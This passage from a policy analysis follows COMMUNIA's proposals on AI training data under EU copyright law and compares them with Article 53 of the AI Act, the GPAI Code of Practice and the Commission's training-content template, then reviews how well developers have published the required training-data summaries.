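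Those developers are mostly publicly funded research organisations. They train models for scientific research, which Article 3 allows, but their funders expect them to release the models under open licences that permit commercial use. Some therefore fear that Article 3 no longer covers them and that they must rely on Article 4. Others avoid using either exception, even when web data would be valuable to their research. COMMUNIA wants the law to state that a research organisation may publish its model weights, datasets and documentation openly and still rely on Article 3.

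This would help public research but also weaken the opt-out, a consequence that COMMUNIA does not discuss. Rightholders cannot opt out of Article 3. If a university trains an image model on the pictures of a photographer who has reserved her rights and publishes the weights, a company can build a product on that model without copying her pictures for training. She would have somewhat more protection if the company trained its own model on the university's dataset, because it would then make its own copies and have to respect her reservation. A condition on commercial reuse might solve this problem, but it would conflict with the open licences that COMMUNIA wants to protect.

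COMMUNIA also proposes a levy on commercial AI systems that operate in the EU and were trained on publicly available information. The money would go to a fund for the institutions that keep such information available, including museums, scientific repositories and projects like Wikipedia. COMMUNIA cites the cost of handling crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, now blocks or slows billions of automated requests that break its rules.

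Open Future reads the submission as keeping the exception and the opt-out and adding the levy. In 2023 Keller warned that the EU's system could not survive generative AI without a generally accepted standard for opting out. Three years later, with no such standard in place, Open Future itself proposed replacing the opt-out with a levy and a right to payment that creators could not sign away. COMMUNIA's levy is not meant to pay for individual acts of copying, and individual creators are not among the beneficiaries it names. Under COMMUNIA's proposal, an illustrator who wanted to be paid for the use of their work in training would still have to opt out and negotiate a licence.

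## Article 53 compared with what COMMUNIA asked for

The negotiators kept both halves of the Spanish compromise, the summary and the link to the opt-out, and put them in Article 53 of the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The article applies to everyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whereas the Parliament had aimed its clause at generative systems. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

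- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and especially for recognising and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, with the help of state-of-the-art technologies (point (c))
- publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (point (d))

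Recitals 105 to 109 explain the two duties. Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties themselves. Recital 105 comes closest to COMMUNIA's view of training. It states that developers may use text and data mining "extensively" to retrieve and analyse content, and that they need permission once a rightholder has opted out. This fits COMMUNIA's classification of training as text and data mining, but it doesn't settle whether every stage of training counts as mining.

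Recital 107, which the Commission quotes in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider might name its main datasets and describe the rest in prose, while taking trade secrets into account. Recital 109 allows small firms to comply in simpler ways, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

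Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the AI Office should check that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but should not go through the data work by work. A rightholder who believes that a developer ignored her opt-out for a particular picture must still sue under copyright law.

### COMMUNIA's verdict in December 2023

COMMUNIA published its assessment on 18 December 2023, ten days after the political deal, based on a leaked text. It found that the compromise struck "a good balance between what is technically feasible and what is legally necessary". It was pleased that the summary covered all training data, and it thought a template could make "sufficiently detailed" much less vague. It still wanted a data trust for datasets that are not public.

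COMMUNIA's one worry was a recital in the leaked text that applied the copyright duty to any provider selling a model in the EU, wherever the scraping and training had taken place. Copyright is territorial, so a company that copies pictures in California is subject to American law for that copying and may plead fair use. COMMUNIA understood why the EU wanted the same conditions for every model on its market, but it could not see how, without an international agreement, EU copyright law would govern copying done abroad before the model reached Europe.

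The legislators kept the rule, reasoning in Recital 106 that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by "applying lower copyright standards". Wolters Kluwer's blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* calls this "particularly controversial".

COMMUNIA's doubt is reasonable, especially since the rule appears only in a recital. But without the rule, a company could train in the United States, ignore every European opt-out and then sell the model in Europe. OpenAI, COMMUNIA's example of a secretive developer, could have done that. The Act can probably make a copyright policy a condition of sale without declaring copying done in the United States unlawful, and that reading is the easiest to defend.

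### Request by request

| COMMUNIA's request | Final rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all training data, not only copyrighted data | Article 53(1)(d) covers all content used for training | Obtained |
| No itemised list | Recital 107 rules out a "technically detailed" summary, and the template requires no list of works | Obtained |
| A concrete standard instead of "sufficiently detailed" | The phrase stays, but providers must follow a template | Mostly obtained |
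| An independent body to set the detail | The AI Office provides the template, but it belongs to the Commission | Partly obtained |
| An explicit link to Article 4(3) | Article 53(1)(c) names it | Obtained |
| A published list of opt-out protocols obeyed | Article 53(1)(c) requires no publication, but the template asks for the protocols | Obtained in 2025, through the template |
| Lighter duties for small and open-source developers | Small firms list fewer websites; open-source developers owe both copyright duties | Partly obtained, for small firms only |
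| Access to closed datasets through a data trust | No provision | Not obtained |

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the technical documentation in points (a) and (b), unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption doesn't cover points (c) and (d), so these providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

In December, COMMUNIA treated the AI Office as the "independent and accountable entity" it had asked for. This was a generous reading, because the Office is part of the European Commission, which proposed the Act.

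### The policy that nobody has to publish

Point (c) differs most from what COMMUNIA asked for. It requires providers to have a copyright policy but not to publish it. The Spanish presidency's text would have required them to publish information about the policy, but negotiators dropped that requirement in the final weeks.

COMMUNIA seems to have overlooked at first that the deal left out the list it had asked for. In November it had proposed that developers release a list of the opt-out protocols they obeyed. Its December post recalled this proposal and said COMMUNIA was pleased to see "such an obligation" in the deal, but the leaked clause required only a policy.

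The Code of Practice gave COMMUNIA another chance to seek what Article 53 had left out, because the Code's drafters took outside comments in several rounds. COMMUNIA argued that the Code could add public commitments to the Act's single disclosure duty, as long as they helped to apply the Act properly.

COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, on the November 2024 draft, asked the drafters to encourage providers to publish their training dates. It reasoned that a developer can exclude an opted-out work from its next model but cannot make a finished model "unlearn" it, so rightholders need the date to know whether they opted out in time. Two months earlier, COMMUNIA had also based this position on the assumption that the model stores no copies of the works, which the Munich rulings have since put in doubt.

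The second draft, of 19 December 2024, committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy. In COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the association asked that the summary include at least:

- the piracy websites that the provider excludes from crawling
- all the crawlers it uses
- the opt-out methods it honours besides robots.txt, and since when

These requests were modest, because a company can write such a list in an afternoon without revealing how it selects or mixes its data.

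The third draft, of 11 March 2025, dropped the commitment and only "encouraged" signatories to publish a summary of the policy. They would also take reasonable measures to let affected rightholders obtain information about the signatories' crawlers and handling of opt-outs. COMMUNIA blamed the companies in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), since a voluntary code can contain only what they are willing to sign. Rightholders were also unhappy. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, objected in *From bad to worse* that providers no longer had to publish their policies and that the requirements for internal policies were vague and unenforceable.

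The final Code of 10 July 2025 kept the weaker wording. COMMUNIA welcomed the Code's stronger commitment on opt-out protocols but called the lack of publication duties "a missed opportunity" in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It thought such duties would have supported the opt-out better than a summary of training content could.

COMMUNIA is right about the Code. Answering rightholders one at a time is a poor substitute for publishing, because an illustrator would have to write to every developer she has heard of, and a researcher or journalist who owns no affected works has no claim to an answer. But COMMUNIA reached this judgment before it had seen the final template, which the Commission published two weeks after the Code. Unlike the Code, the template is compulsory, and every provider must use it to describe how it respected opt-outs, "including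 the opt-out protocols and solutions honoured". Providers must also describe what the suppliers of third-party datasets did, although the final Code had dropped its commitments on this point. So COMMUNIA did get a published list of protocols, but not the list of excluded piracy sites or the date from which a provider has honoured each method.

### What the template made of "sufficiently detailed"

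The AI Office had shown participants an outline of the template while the Code was still in draft. The outline would have required providers to name their "main/large" datasets and the top 10% of the domains they had scraped. According to COMMUNIA's account of the consultation, civil society groups and rightholders wanted complete lists of both, while the AI companies wanted to disclose no domains and to decide for themselves which datasets were large.

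The European Commission kept the 10% and defined a public dataset as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the publicly available data used for any one type of content, such as images. The provider must name and link to each large public dataset. It has to disclose much less about private datasets, which it names only if their use is already publicly known and otherwise describes in general terms. For data licensed from rightholders or their representatives, it need only say that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.

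A provider that scrapes data itself must identify its crawlers, describe their behaviour (for instance, whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt), give the months in which they collected data, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms have the lighter duty that COMMUNIA wanted for small developers, and list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each scraped ten million domains, a large company would have to list a million and a start-up 1,000.

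A provider can also avoid listing domains by taking its web pages from Common Crawl, because the domain list covers only what the provider scraped itself or had scraped on its behalf. The provider then reports Common Crawl as a public dataset. A rightholder could search that archive, but only if she knew which release the provider had used.

In September 2024, COMMUNIA asked for "a weighted list of the top domains", the crawling method, the time of collection and the cut-off date for new opt-outs. The template covers the method and the months of collection, but not the weights or the cut-off date. Weights would show whether a stock-photo agency had supplied a tenth or a thousandth of a model's training pictures, which would be useful to the agency when negotiating a licence.

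COMMUNIA had also wanted disclosure of each licensor's name and whether the licence was exclusive. The Commission left this out on the grounds that the rightholders concerned are parties to the contract. That reasoning works for a publisher that signs for itself, but less well for a photographer whose agency licensed its whole archive, since she may never have seen the contract.

Under the template, the photographer from the earlier example should learn whether a developer took a large amount of material from her agency's site, roughly when, and which opt-out protocols the developer says it obeyed. She will not learn whether it copied her ferry picture. If the site falls below the cut-off, she can only ask the developer, and the Commission recommends, but does not require, that it answer.

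Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the template with covering every stage of training, but criticises its broad size ranges. For example, a provider may report that it used between one million and one billion images. Exact figures would help researchers compare models, but would do little for an individual rightholder.

Before the template existed, Buick (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Copyright and AI training data*, arguing that disclosure only helps people enforce existing law and so cannot repair a flawed opt-out. The timing supports this, because a provider has to publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, long after the copying is finished. A creator who finds her website on the list can opt out of the next model or go to court over this one. COMMUNIA would answer that without disclosure she could do neither with much confidence, and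 Buick agrees that transparency is necessary.

### What developers have published

Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps in it if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. The Commission could not enforce either duty until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

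The large companies mostly did not publish proper summaries of their training data in the first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, with a single sentence on its training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found similarly brief descriptions for Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, although all three companies had signed the Code. Open Future suspected that each was waiting for another to go first, and that proper summaries would show them all training on much the same material, namely everything publicly available.

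In the first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites, model repositories and technical reports in January 2026. They found only four summaries of training content, plus a document from Microsoft that resembled one, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria, grouped under transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

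| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote in its document that it follows the laws on personal information. The scores are not findings on legality, because the researchers chose the weights and counted optional fields as compulsory. A company can also score high while disclosing little. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, and the template has almost no questions about such data.

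The large developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 and believed that 20 more were missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Grades averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which release. Some providers, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. No provider named the websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary gave no information on scraped domains, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments.

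The domain list is the part of the template closest to what COMMUNIA requested in September 2024. As of August nobody had supplied one, so Open Future's suspicion that the lists would all look alike remains untested.

In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 training-data summaries, a quarter of them from Microsoft. Another 46 models, including 14 from Google, appeared to lack one, though that count is preliminary and one summary can sometimes cover several models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received the best grades.

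COMMUNIA feared that disclosure would burden small and open developers most, but several of them have completed the summary form far better than the richest AI companies. Their task may have been easier, because developers that build on public datasets have less to describe and less to hide. Still, a lack of staff is very unlikely to explain the poor summaries from OpenAI and Google.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It wrote to developers that had published no summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores the request can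 expect a second one, and then a fine for failing to reply.
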